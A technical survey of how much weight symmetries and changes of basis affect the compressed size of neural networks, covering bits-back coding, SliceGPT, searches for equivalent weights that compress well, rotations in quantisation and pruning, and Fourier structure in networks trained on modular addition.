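The total is about 26 million numbers out of 6.7 billion, or 0.4%. So if the codec stores every weight in 16 bits, the known exact symmetries account for very little of the description length of an ordinary transformer.

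### Bits-back coding

The formula gives the length of an ideal code but no practical way to build one, because 512! settings are too many to list or sum over. Bits-back coding reaches the same length without the sum. The sender uses other data, which it has to transmit anyway, to make the arbitrary choice of setting.

The toy network's original 11-bit setting has two different hidden units, which can be sent in either order. Suppose the sender also has an unrelated file to transmit. The sender puts the units in alphabetical order of their codewords if the file's next bit is 0, and in reverse order if it is 1. The network works either way, and the receiver can read the file's next bit from the order. The 11 bits deliver both the network and one bit of the file, so the network effectively takes only 10 bits.

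With more than two options, the sender needs a way to turn a string of bits into a random choice, and the receiver needs a way to recover the bits from that choice. The sender can use an ordinary decoder, and the receiver can use the matching encoder. As Flamich (2024) explains in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, the output of a good compressor looks like fair coin tosses. Running the decoder on coin tosses therefore produces a random sample with the probabilities that the code assumes, and encoding the sample gives back the coin tosses.

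The message can be pictured as a stack of bits, where bits are added and removed at the top. The sender encodes a layer of 512 units as follows.

1. Put the units into an agreed order, for example by sorting them by their weights.
2. Decode one of the 512! orders from the top of the stack, which removes 3,875 bits.
3. Rearrange the units into that order and encode their weights, which adds L(w) bits.

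The receiver reverses these steps.

1. Decode the weights, which removes L(w) bits.
2. Sort the units and compare the result with the order in which they arrived. This reveals which order the sender chose.
3. Encode that order, which puts the 3,875 bits back on the stack, ready for further decoding.

The layer has added L(w) − log₂ 512! bits to the message. The same steps work for any symmetry, as long as the receiver can determine which equivalent setting the sender chose.

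When equivalent settings have different lengths, choosing among them uniformly isn't quite optimal. If the sender picks setting w′ with probability q(w′), the net length is on average −log₂ p(w′) + log₂ q(w′) bits. For the toy function, a uniform choice among the 22 settings gives 10.27 − 4.46 = 5.81 bits. Choosing each setting with probability proportional to p(w′) selects shorter settings more often and reduces the average to the ideal 5.68 bits.

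Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, and describe it as originally a thought experiment. One practical obstacle was that bits-back coding needs the most recent bits first, but arithmetic coding, a standard way to get close to the ideal length, works like a queue and returns the oldest symbol first. A workaround from 1997 typically wasted between 2 and 32 bits per item. Townsend and colleagues avoided this waste by using asymmetric numeral systems, a newer method that works like a stack and returns the newest symbol first. They compressed MNIST images to within about 1% of the theoretical length.

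A simpler approach is to always send the units in sorted order, but this saves bits only if the code's probabilities take the sorting into account. Severo and colleagues point out that a list with a known order contains log₂ n! fewer bits of information. To get that saving, the code has to rule out units that would have come earlier, and updating the probabilities this way is slow when each item has a huge number of possible values. A codec that treats every weight independently uses exactly as many bits for the sorted layer as for any other order.

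### The initial bits

The sender can't decode an order from an empty stack, so with nothing else to transmit, the sender has to start with random bits, which become part of the message. Townsend and colleagues needed about 400 of them, which is negligible for a whole set of images. But for a single object, Kunze and colleagues note, the initial bits use up the saving.

At least two methods solve this problem, which looks serious for a network because a network is a single object. The sender can first encode the parts that don't need bits-back coding, so that the stack already holds enough bits when the sender needs them. Severo and colleagues instead build the ordering one unit at a time. The sender picks one of the 512 units, which takes 9 bits from the stack, and encodes it, which adds thousands. The sender then picks one of the remaining 511, and so on. The total saving is still log₂ 512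 + log₂ 511 + … = log₂ 512! bits, but the sender needs only 9 bits to start. *Random Permutation Codes* (Severo, 2024) develops a family of such codes that also covers graphs and clusterings.

### SliceGPT and its extra rotations

The largest savings that He and colleagues report come from models already processed with SliceGPT. Ashkboos and colleagues developed this method from the rotation symmetry of the residual stream to make models smaller.

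1. Run sample text through the model and collect the residual stream's vectors at each block (an attention layer or a feed-forward layer).
2. Find the principal components of these vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along them.
3. Rotate the weights so that these directions become the coordinate axes.
4. Delete the least important coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

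The rotation leaves the function unchanged, but deleting coordinates changes it. Ashkboos and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Deleting 20% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 5.47 to 6.64, and deleting 30% raised it to 8.12.

SliceGPT was originally meant to use one rotation for the whole model, but the important directions differed from block to block. It therefore needs extra matrices on the residual stream to convert from one block's coordinates to the next. These matrices take up space, so in He and colleagues' measurements, deleting 20% of the coordinates made the models only 9 to 10% smaller.

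The extra matrices also create new symmetries. In an ordinary transformer, all layers have to share one rotation. After SliceGPT, one can rotate the stretch of the residual stream between two extra matrices independently of the rest, because the matrices at either end can absorb the rotation. Each transformer layer has two such stretches, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part, and therefore two free rotations.

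### Recovering a random rotation

To use bits-back coding here, the receiver has to work out which rotation the sender chose. He and colleagues first rotate each stretch into an agreed position. Let W be the matrix that writes to the stretch, arranged so that a rotation Q turns W into WQ. They choose the agreed position so that WᵀW is diagonal. After the sender applies a random Q, the receiver can compute

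(WQ)ᵀ(WQ) = Qᵀ(WᵀW)Q.

This product is a diagonal matrix between a rotation and its transpose. Eigendecomposition, a standard procedure for symmetric matrices, recovers these factors, including Q, if the diagonal entries all differ and the sender and receiver agree on their order. It can't determine the sign of each row of Q, because flipping the sign of a row leaves the product unchanged. The sender therefore adds one bit per row, or d bits for each rotation.

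The sender also needs a way to turn bits into a rotation. He and colleagues take d(d + 1)/2 numbers from the stack, arrange them in a symmetric matrix, and use its eigendecomposition to get a rotation and d eigenvalues. They keep the rotation and put the eigenvalues back on the stack. This removes a net d(d − 1)/2 numbers, which is how many free numbers a rotation has. The method doesn't produce uniformly distributed rotations, which would be ideal, but He and colleagues were content with one that worked in practice.

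The initial bits come from the embedding matrix, which the sender encodes first. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the matrix holds 131 million numbers, far more than the 8.4 million that the first rotation needs.

Rounding causes more trouble. Each rotated weight has to fit into 16 bits, so the receiver recovers a slightly wrong Q. This introduces errors into W when the receiver rotates it back, and into the numbers that go back on the stack, which are weights the receiver has yet to decode. If codewords varied in length, one wrong value could make everything after it unreadable. He and colleagues use 16 bits for every number, so an error in one doesn't make later ones unreadable.

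The sender also runs the decoder in advance, finds the values that will come out wrong by more than a threshold, and transmits their positions and correct values. The threshold was 0.01 for one family of models and 0.005 for the other. At a width of 4,096, correcting one of the numbers that went into a rotation takes 40 bits. Few values had errors above the threshold, so the corrections added little to the total.

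### What the experiment saved

He and colleagues tested four sizes of OPT, an older family of language models, as well as Llama-2 7B. They deleted 20%, 25% or 30% of the coordinates in each. The method needs no training and ran on a consumer processor. These are the results for deleting 20%, with sizes as a percentage of the original model.

| Model | Size after SliceGPT | Size after bits-back coding | Perplexity before and after bits-back coding |
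|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.5% | 86.2% | 16.59, 16.60 |
| OPT 2.7B | 90.8% | 86.2% | 13.89, 13.95 |
| OPT 6.7B | 90.7% | 85.9% | 11.63, 11.71 |
| OPT 13B | 90.8% | 86.0% | 10.75, 10.77 |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.6% | 85.9% | 6.86, 6.98 |

Across the fifteen combinations of model and deletion rate, the method saved between 3.3% and 4.8% of the original size, which He and colleagues summarise as 3 to 5%. The saving was between 4.1% and 5.3% of the already reduced model's size. Flamich's thesis reports savings of up to 5 to 7% for the same method, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

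He and colleagues also measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.70 percentage points to a gain of 0.55. Because some scores went up, they think the differences are probably random. This is plausible for the accuracies, but perplexity got worse in 14 of the 15 cases, by up to 0.12, so the decoded models are probably very slightly worse. This damage is small compared with the damage from the deletion itself.

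He and colleagues had predicted a saving of about 10%. They counted each layer as six weight matrices and two extra ones, all square before slicing. If a fraction r of the coordinates remains, the two rotations then save a share of r/(6 + 2r). But the feed-forward matrices in these models aren't square. In OPT, the feed-forward hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, so its two matrices are as large as eight square ones. This changes the six in the formula to twelve and lowers the prediction to 5.9% when r is 0.8 and 5.2% when r is 0.7, only slightly above the measured savings. The matrix shapes therefore seem to explain more of the shortfall than the embedding and output matrices, which the calculation leaves out and which he and colleagues consider the main cause.

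Two rotations have about r²d² free numbers, half the number of entries in the two extra matrices that SliceGPT adds, so bits-back coding recovers about half the space those matrices take up. An ordinary transformer has no such matrices and only one free rotation of the residual stream, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary models waste 5% of their bits on symmetry.

The method also suits codecs that use a fixed number of bits for every number, such as 16, because all rotations of a matrix then have the same encoded length. With a codec that gives short codewords to common values, a random rotation could add more bits than bits-back coding recovers, because it spreads the values out. Rounding errors also become much larger when weights have only a few allowed values, and He and colleagues leave extremely quantised networks as an open problem.

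### Removing the freedom directly

Some redundancy is easier to remove without any random choice. A rank-r matrix with m rows and n columns takes r(m + n) numbers when stored as two factors, and the free r × r matrix between the factors makes r² of them redundant. *Pivoting Factorization* (2025) multiplies the factors out and picks r rows from which one can build all the others. It stores those rows in full and only r coefficients for each of the remaining m − r rows. This takes

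rn + r(m − r) = r(m + n) − r²

numbers, plus a short list of which rows it picked. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, the saving is only 100 numbers out of 20,000. At rank 500, the two factors take a million numbers, as many as the full matrix, and the new format takes 750,000. *FermiGrad-SVD* (2025) uses a similar method with columns as a second, lossless stage of compression.

The same approach could remove the largest entry in the table for Llama-2 7B. In each attention head, one can usually choose the free matrix so that a 128 × 128 block of the value matrix becomes the identity. The sender can then leave that block out, and the receiver can fill it in. Rounding would still introduce small errors.

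Symmetry can also be used to find equivalent weights that compress well. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (Lamaakal, 2026) borrows an idea from video compression, where most frames contain only the changes from earlier ones. The method reorders hidden units and attention heads so that each layer resembles the one before it, then encodes mostly the differences. It also transmits the permutations so the receiver can restore the original order. A receiver that only needs the function could keep the new order, which would save the bits spent on the permutations. Koike-Akino leaves the compressor unchanged and searches for equivalent weights that compress to a smaller file.

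Searching this way can help only if equivalent settings have different lengths. With a fixed 16 bits per weight, they all have the same length, and the waste depends almost entirely on the architecture, so it cancels when we compare two networks of the same design, unless one has repeated or idle units. With codecs that exploit zeros, repeated values or similar layers, the waste may not cancel.

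## How much does a compressor's answer change between equivalent weights?

Switching to equivalent weights can change the length measured with the same codec by less than 0.01% or by about a third. On trained language models, the changes have been tiny with lossless compressors, which reproduce every weight exactly. Changes are much larger with codecs that delete or round weights.

Magnitude pruning, the simplest case, sets every weight with an absolute value below a threshold to zero, so the codec can leave that weight out. Suppose two ReLU units read the same input x and feed the same output. One has incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and the other has (100, 0.01). Both products are 1, so for positive x each unit adds x to the output, for a total of 2x. With a threshold of 0.1, pruning sets the 0.01 weight to zero, which removes the second unit's contribution and reduces the output to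 x. Rescaling the second unit to (1, 1) before pruning would leave the function unchanged, and pruning would then remove nothing.

Some pruning methods avoid this particular problem. Wanda, a baseline in *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of the input it receives. The weight of 0.01 receives inputs 100 times as large, so it gets the same score as an outgoing weight of 1. The incoming weight's score rises by a factor of 100, but so would the scores of the unit's other incoming weights, so their ranking within the unit stays the same.

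### Searching for smaller files

A lossless compressor deletes nothing, so only the file size can differ between equivalent weights. Koike-Akino gives an example with two small matrices applied one after the other with nothing nonlinear in between. B has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1, 1/2), and A has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8). Multiplying the columns of B by 2 and 4 and dividing the matching rows of A by the same numbers leaves the product BA unchanged. B then has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and both rows of A are (1, 2).

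The original eight entries take six different values. Two values occur twice and need 2 bits per entry, and four occur once and need 3 bits, so the entropy is 2.5 bits per entry. The new matrices contain four 1s and four 2s, so their entropy is 1 bit per entry. The total falls from 20 bits to 8, not counting the table of values that the receiver also needs.

Real weights are much less regular. To search a trained model for equivalent weights that compress better, Koike-Akino repeats three steps.

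1. Propose a few changes to one part of the model, such as reordering the hidden units of a SwiGLU layer, rescaling them by powers of two, or changing the basis between an attention head's values and outputs.
2. Audit each proposal by running the stored model, and reject it if any sampled output differs.
3. Measure the size of the whole compressed model, and keep the change only if the file is smaller.

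The slowest audits run only on candidates that have already produced a smaller file. The search must end because every accepted change saves at least one byte.

The main test used SmolLM2-135M, an open language model with about 135 million weights. Zstandard, a common general-purpose compressor, reduced the weights from about 269 million bytes to 208,502,655. The exact search saved another 14,416 bytes, or 0.007%. On the larger SmolLM2-360M, it saved 14,205 bytes out of 560 million. An older version of Zstandard on another system made the smaller model's compressed file 830,000 bytes larger, a difference almost 60 times the search's saving.

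The changes the search can make probably explain much of this. Reordering units doesn't affect how often each value occurs, and multiplying by a power of two changes only a weight's exponent. The remaining digits of a trained weight look almost random, and neither change makes them more regular, so a compressor can save more space only if some exponents become more common or byte patterns happen to line up.

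Such patterns also depend on what else is in the file. When Koike-Akino optimised each module separately, the savings added up to 67,971 bytes, but only 6,194 remained after Zstandard compressed the whole model as one stream. The 14,416-byte saving came from measuring the whole file at every step.

The savings also depend on the compressor. Koike-Akino repeated the search with gzip and Brotli, two other general-purpose compressors, and measured each resulting model with all three. The table gives the bytes saved.

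| Compressor used in the search | Measured with Zstandard | Measured with gzip | Measured with Brotli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zstandard | 14,416 | 6,134 | 5,039 |
| gzip | 3,344 | 14,487 | 6,570 |
| Brotli | 2,482 | 10,501 | 15,801 |

Each compressor's best weights were the ones the search had found with that compressor. The weights chosen for Zstandard saved only 256 bytes under ZipNN, a compressor designed for network weights.

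### Larger savings that change the function

Koike-Akino also reports reductions of up to 23.4%, but these come from a second search that is allowed to change the function slightly, so they are not symmetry effects. This search can round weights to fewer significant binary digits, dropping up to four of the eight in the BF16 format, or set a small fraction of the weights to zero. Here the audit allows the outputs to differ but limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones.

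On SmolLM2-360M, the loosest limit reduced the compressed size by 131 million bytes, about 9,000 times the exact saving. Perplexity rose by 0.9% on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and by 5.0% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A slightly stricter limit gave almost the same reduction, 23.3%, and raised perplexity by only 0.7% and 2.4%.

The search edited 96 matrices, each with 960 × 2,560 entries, so the largest saving is about 4.4 bits per editable weight. Dropping four nearly random bits from each weight would save roughly that much, so the method is in effect a mild form of quantisation. This would also explain why the saving carries over to other compressors, since none of them can shrink random bits much. The same weights were 23.1% smaller under gzip, 23.9% under Brotli and 24.4% under ZipNN.

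### Why a small saving doesn't set a limit

The 14,416 bytes are a lower bound on what exact changes could save, because the search considered only some symmetries and accepted one change at a time. It would miss a pair of changes that each increase the file size but together reduce it.

A search limited to certain changes of basis can miss a large saving and wrongly suggest that the choice of basis doesn't matter. One of Koike-Akino's control experiments used a series of synthetic low-rank updates, each stored as a product of two factors, and deliberately scrambled the basis between the factors. The series took 6,162 bytes to store. Searches limited to permutations with sign flips, or to rotations, saved nothing, but allowing any invertible matrix reduced the size to 2,744 bytes, a saving of 55.5%.

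A larger set of options doesn't guarantee a better result either. In the search that allowed small functional changes, one version could drop one bit from each weight and another could drop up to four. The second version had every option the first had, but at one strict limit on the change in SmolLM2-360M's behaviour, it saved 22 million bytes while the first saved 40 million, because large early edits can use up the allowed change.

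Changing the basis of naturally trained low-rank updates saved little. For a public adapter (a small set of low-rank updates that adapts a language model to a new task), the best change of basis found saved 857 bytes out of 4.3 million. For a series of five checkpoints from another training run, adjusting 784 separate bases saved 97 bytes out of 60.6 million. Koike-Akino suggests that training had kept the factors in a stable basis, so there was little scrambling to undo. That seems plausible, but these searches were also limited.

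The order of the SwiGLU units also shows that more redundancy remains. SmolLM2-135M has 30 layers with 1,536 of these units each, and their order alone accounts for about 53,000 bytes. Bits-back coding could in principle recover all of these bytes, whereas a search only picks an order that happens to compress well.

### Preparing weights for quantisation

Engineers most often use equivalent weights to prepare a network for quantisation. A typical uniform quantiser divides the weights into groups, stores one step size, or scale, for each group, and rounds each weight to a multiple of that step. With b bits per weight, the step is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group.

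*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, measures this with the crest factor, which is the largest absolute value in a group of weights divided by the group's root mean square. It is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value, and √G if only one of the G weights is nonzero. At a fixed number of bits, the quantization step is proportional to the crest factor, so halving the crest factor halves the rounding error. Each extra bit also roughly halves the step, so halving the crest factor reduces the error about as much as adding one bit per weight.

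If many units share one scale, a unit with an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 causes the other units in its layer to be rounded more coarsely. Scale equalisation rescales a unit so that its largest incoming weight, a, and its largest outgoing weight, b, both become √(ab). It multiplies the incoming weights by √(b/a) and divides the outgoing ones by the same factor, which turns (100, 0.01) into (1, 1). But if the codec already stores a separate scale for each unit's incoming weights, rescaling has no effect on how precisely it rounds them. Rescaling also can't remove an outlier among a unit's incoming weights, because it multiplies all of them by the same factor.

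If a quantiser rounds each weight separately, with one scale for the whole matrix, reordering the units doesn't change any weight's rounded value. Reordering can change the result of vector quantisation, which replaces small blocks of weights with entries from a shared codebook. For example, if the blocks are pairs, a column of 1, 5, 1, 5 can be stored exactly with one codebook entry, (1, 5). Reordered as 1, 1, 5, 5, the column needs two entries, (1, 1) and (5, 5).

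Martinez, Shewakramani and colleagues (2020), in *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune*, searched for an order that makes the blocks similar to one another. If the blocks follow a bell curve with covariance matrix Σ, an information-theoretic lower bound on the error of a codebook with k entries and blocks of d weights is

k^(−2/d) × d × det(Σ)^(1/d).

The order affects only the determinant, so they looked for a permutation that makes it small. They first put rows with similar variances at the same position within their blocks, then tried 1,000 random swaps and kept those that reduced the determinant. Layers joined by residual connections had to share one permutation.

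The gains were modest. ResNet-18, an image classifier, rose from 62.29% to 62.55% accuracy after compression and further training. An object detector's standard precision score rose from 35.8 to 36.3, compared with 37.9 for the uncompressed model.

Rotations can remove outliers that rescaling and reordering can't, because each new coordinate mixes many old ones. A vector with 4,096 coordinates, all but one of them zero, has a crest factor of 64. A random rotation typically reduces it to about 4, which saves about 4 bits per weight in this extreme case. *QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 up to a common factor, with randomly chosen signs. SpinQuant, a 2025 method by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, learns the rotation instead. According to *Activation Denoising* (2026), learning rotations in this style for 3-bit weights took 36 minutes for a model with 1 billion weights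 and about two hours for one with 13 billion.

Learning the rotation can improve results. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) reports that plain rounding raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 5.47 to about 19,500, compared with 19.3 using QuaRot's rotation and 9.7 using SpinQuant's learned rotation. *SignRot* (2026) adjusts the signs in the rotation to handle the largest outliers. Adding it to QuaRot reduced perplexity from 5.40 to 5.32 in one LLaMA model, but only from 6.10 to 6.09 in another. QuaRot and SpinQuant were both designed largely to remove outliers from the values a model computes as it runs. Those values are not part of the model's description, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect on the weights.

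*How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (Li, 2026) gives results for weights alone. GPTQ is a widely used method that rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Li compared versions of GPTQ at equal length, measured as the entropy of the rounded weights. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText, which without quantisation is 16.72 for the Qwen model and 7.22 for the Llama model.

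| Model | Bits per weight | GPTQ | GPTQ with a random rotation | Separate step for each column, no rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 152.95 | 26.93 | 26.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 23.53 | 18.80 | 17.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 41.37 | 11.18 | 10.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 12.81 | 7.85 | 7.76 |

The Llama model does better at 2 bits per weight with a rotation than at 3 bits without one. The measured number of bits this model needs to reach a perplexity of 12.81 would therefore fall by more than a third after rotation. Most of these results come from a single sample of calibration text, but the gap is far larger than any difference that Koike-Akino found with exact changes and lossless compressors. The rotation takes almost no bits to describe, because the sender and receiver can generate it from an agreed random seed, and the receiver can undo it after decoding.

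The last column of the table suggests that much of the benefit of rotation can be had without rotating. GPTQ uses one step size for all the columns of a matrix, even though rounding errors in some columns affect the output much more than errors in others. A rotation evens out these differences. A codec with a separate step size for each column can handle them in the original coordinates, and it did slightly better in all four rows. *CurveTQ* (2026) similarly argues that a rotation evens out several properties of the weights at once, and it handles each one explicitly without rotating.

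### Why no basis is best for every codec

A Hadamard rotation turns the weights (8, 1, 1, 1) into (5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5). The first new weight is half the sum of the old ones, and each of the other three is half the sum with a different pair of weights subtracted instead of added. The sum of squares is 67 in both bases, and rotating back doesn't change the size of an error, so errors in the two bases are directly comparable.

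A uniform quantiser with 3 bits per weight has a step of 8/3 in the original basis. It stores the 8 exactly but rounds each 1 to zero, for a total squared error of 3. After the rotation the step is 5.5/3 and each 3.5 becomes about 3.67, so the error falls to 0.08. If the codec instead keeps only the largest weight and sets the others to zero, the same rotation raises the error from 3 to 36.75.

Codes that can assign different numbers of bits to different coordinates work best when a few coordinates hold most of the energy (the sum of squares), which has been the standard advice for compressing signals since the 1960s. Quantisers that share a scale and use the same number of bits everywhere work best when the energy is spread evenly. Jokar calls this opposition the Great Inversion. *Deep Neural Network inference with reduced word length* (2018) had made a related point about training. Penalising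 the absolute values of weights produces many zeros and a few large weights, which suits pruning, while penalising mainly the largest weights produces a compact range, which suits quantisation.

A rotation can make a variable-length code produce longer output even if the code deletes nothing. Suppose two independent columns of weights are normally distributed with variances 16 and 1, and the codec rounds both with the same fine step. The average length per weight is a constant plus half the base-2 logarithm of the variance, averaged over the columns. Ignoring the constant, this is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 bit in the original basis. A 45-degree rotation gives both columns a variance of 8.5, which raises the average to ½ log₂ 8.5, or 1.54 bits. The rotated columns are correlated, but a codec that encodes each column separately can't use that correlation to save the extra 0.54 bits.

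Li measured this penalty in 64 layers of two language models. It was usually small and less than the benefit of rotating, with a median between 0.005 and 0.036 bits per weight depending on the type of layer. In one layer in the first block of the Llama model, however, some inputs were almost always near zero, and the penalty was 1.36 bits. Rotating that layer increased the extra length that GPTQ needs, compared with a codec with separate steps, from 1.31 to 1.68 bits per weight, while rotating each of the other 63 layers reduced it.

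By contrast, *ICQuant* (2025) found that random rotations reduced quantisation error most in the first block, because its weights had the most extreme outliers. Later blocks gained little, since their weights already resembled a bell curve. The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different codecs. A rotation can help a uniform quantiser most, and hurt a variable-length code most, when a layer's weights are very uneven.

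Gu and colleagues use rotations for the opposite purpose from QuaRot. They score the importance of each weight before pruning, then concentrate the importance in fewer weights by rotating the residual stream and the attention values. They learn these rotations by treating the scores as probabilities and minimising their entropy. The total importance stays the same, but the pruned weights account for less of it.

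After magnitude pruning removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 198.88 without the rotations and 9.27 with them, compared with 6.85 for the full model. With SparseGPT, a stronger pruning method, the rotations lowered perplexity from 8.46 to 7.60. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) places this method in the same family as SliceGPT. Both add matrices to the residual stream. For Llama-3 8B, Gu and colleagues count about 0.5 billion extra parameters, or 6.7% of the original model. A fair description length has to include them, and they make up a larger share of the model once half the original weights are pruned.

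Even among quantisers, the best rotation depends on the rounding method and the number format. *OptRot* (2025) tested SpinQuant rotations learned while quantising either the weights or the intermediate values. When the weights were then quantised by plain rounding, the rotations learned with quantised weights were much better. When they were quantised with GPTQ, the choice hardly mattered, with perplexities of 6.69 and 6.71 for Llama-3.1 8B. Jokar reports that for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale, a fixed rotation of the whole vector does serious damage, while a rotation within each block helps. The survey does not explain this contrast.

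The best codec also depends on the weights. For normally distributed weights, *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) compared 4-bit rounding with removing 75% of the weights. The mean squared error was about 1/80 of the weights' mean square for rounding and more than a quarter of it for pruning. Pruning was better only at very high compression and when the weights had many large outliers. Random rotations tend to remove such outliers, so they can change which of two codecs gives the shorter description.

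Jokar notes that all rotations are equally good when the weights follow a bell curve and the codec gives every coordinate its own scale and the same number of bits. Each coordinate's error is then proportional to its variance, and a rotation doesn't change the sum of the variances.

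## Why are modular-addition networks sparse only in a Fourier basis?

Researchers know which basis gives a short code for the weights of networks that learn addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, each with its own weights, and nothing indicates that 7 comes after 6. After training, the weights usually form waves across the labels. They contain hardly any zeros when written label by label, but nearly all their coefficients are close to zero when they are written as a sum of waves.

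### Adding with angles

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and put each label x on a circle at the angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/p. Adding labels then means adding angles, and going all the way round the circle takes care of the remainder. A network can store cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) for each label and combine two labels a and b with the usual formulas:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

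sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc).

If p is prime, the score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. This last step is linear because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed weights.

One frequency is enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin is tiny. At p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 whatever the frequency. Combining several frequencies widens the margin because different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores highly at both of these frequencies but only −0.65 at frequency 52.

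For odd p, any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and sines and cosines at frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, with coefficients given by the discrete Fourier transform. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why these waves suit addition. In complex notation, the wave of frequency k is χ(x) = e^(2πikx/p), which satisfies χ(x + c) = χ(c)χ(x). Shifting every label by c therefore multiplies each wave by a number without mixing frequencies. A network can do the addition with any single frequency, so it can leave most of them out.

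The sparsity is not visible in the label basis, where each coordinate corresponds to one input x. For an odd prime p, the vector with entries cos(ωx) has no zeros, and every nonzero frequency gives the same p values in a different order. A code whose length depends only on the histogram of the entries therefore gives all these vectors the same length.

### Gromov's weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a complete network that does this. It has one hidden layer and no biases, and each hidden unit squares its input. A unit with frequency k has three sets of weights:

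- cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number, n;
- cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number, m;
- cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for each possible answer, q.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

To see why this works, call the three angles α, β and γ. The unit outputs

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

Multiplying by the outgoing weight cos γ turns the term cos(α + β) into ½ cos(α + β − γ) + ½ cos(α + β + γ). In the first of these terms, the phases cancel and leave ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). When q is the correct answer, this equals ½ for every unit, so the contributions add up. All the other terms keep a random phase, so they largely cancel across units, and more completely in wider networks.

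Gromov found by experiment that the same weights also work with ReLU, though the network has to be wider. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for odd primes by showing that, with random phases, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the width grows.

Training produces weights similar to those given by Gromov's formula. In Gromov's trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task and shows a hidden unit that matches the formula almost perfectly at frequency 11.

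Gromov also measured how periodic the weights were, using the inverse participation ratio. For each unit, this is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients of its incoming weights, after the coefficients are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/D if D coefficients are equal in magnitude and the rest are zero. The average over units rose from the start of training, and rose faster around the time the network began to generalise. It stayed below the value for the exact solution, so the trained weights still contained some noise.

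The best basis depends on the task. For n² + m² modulo p, Gromov's solution replaces n with n² inside the cosine. The ordinary Fourier transform spreads such a weight vector over all the frequencies, but a decoder that first squares each label needs only one frequency to describe it.

### Fourier structure in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and has a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads, 512 ReLU units and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes, using Adam with weight decay. The model soon memorised the training pairs but learned to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

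The embedding matrix has a column of 128 numbers for each label. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform across the labels and measured the length of the resulting vector for each wave. Only six of the 56 frequencies had vectors of non-negligible length, and later parts of the model made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They found the same frequencies in the 113 × 512 matrix that turns the activations of the ReLU units into scores. This matrix is the product of two stored matrices and leaves out the connection that bypasses the ReLU units, which hardly affects the scores. The ten sines and cosines at the five key frequencies reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm. For 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the unit's activation, and the outgoing weights of these units consist almost entirely of that frequency.

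Each of these findings suggests a shorter code for the matrix. The sizes below assume 16 bits per number and ignore the approximation errors.

| What the code exploits | Numbers to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57,856 | 925,696 |
| rank 10 | 6,150 | 98,400 |
| ten known Fourier directions | 5,120 | about 82,000 |
| one frequency for each of 433 units | 1,656 | about 28,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from low rank, which doesn't depend on the basis. Knowing that the ten directions are waves only removes the need to store them. The last step saves much more, but it requires the Fourier basis for the answers and the original basis for the hidden units at the same time.

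Nanda and colleagues checked that the model relies on these frequencies by removing parts of it. Before the removals, the test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies from the scores reduced the loss by 70%.
- Restricting the activations to the ten directions halved the loss. Removing those directions instead raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

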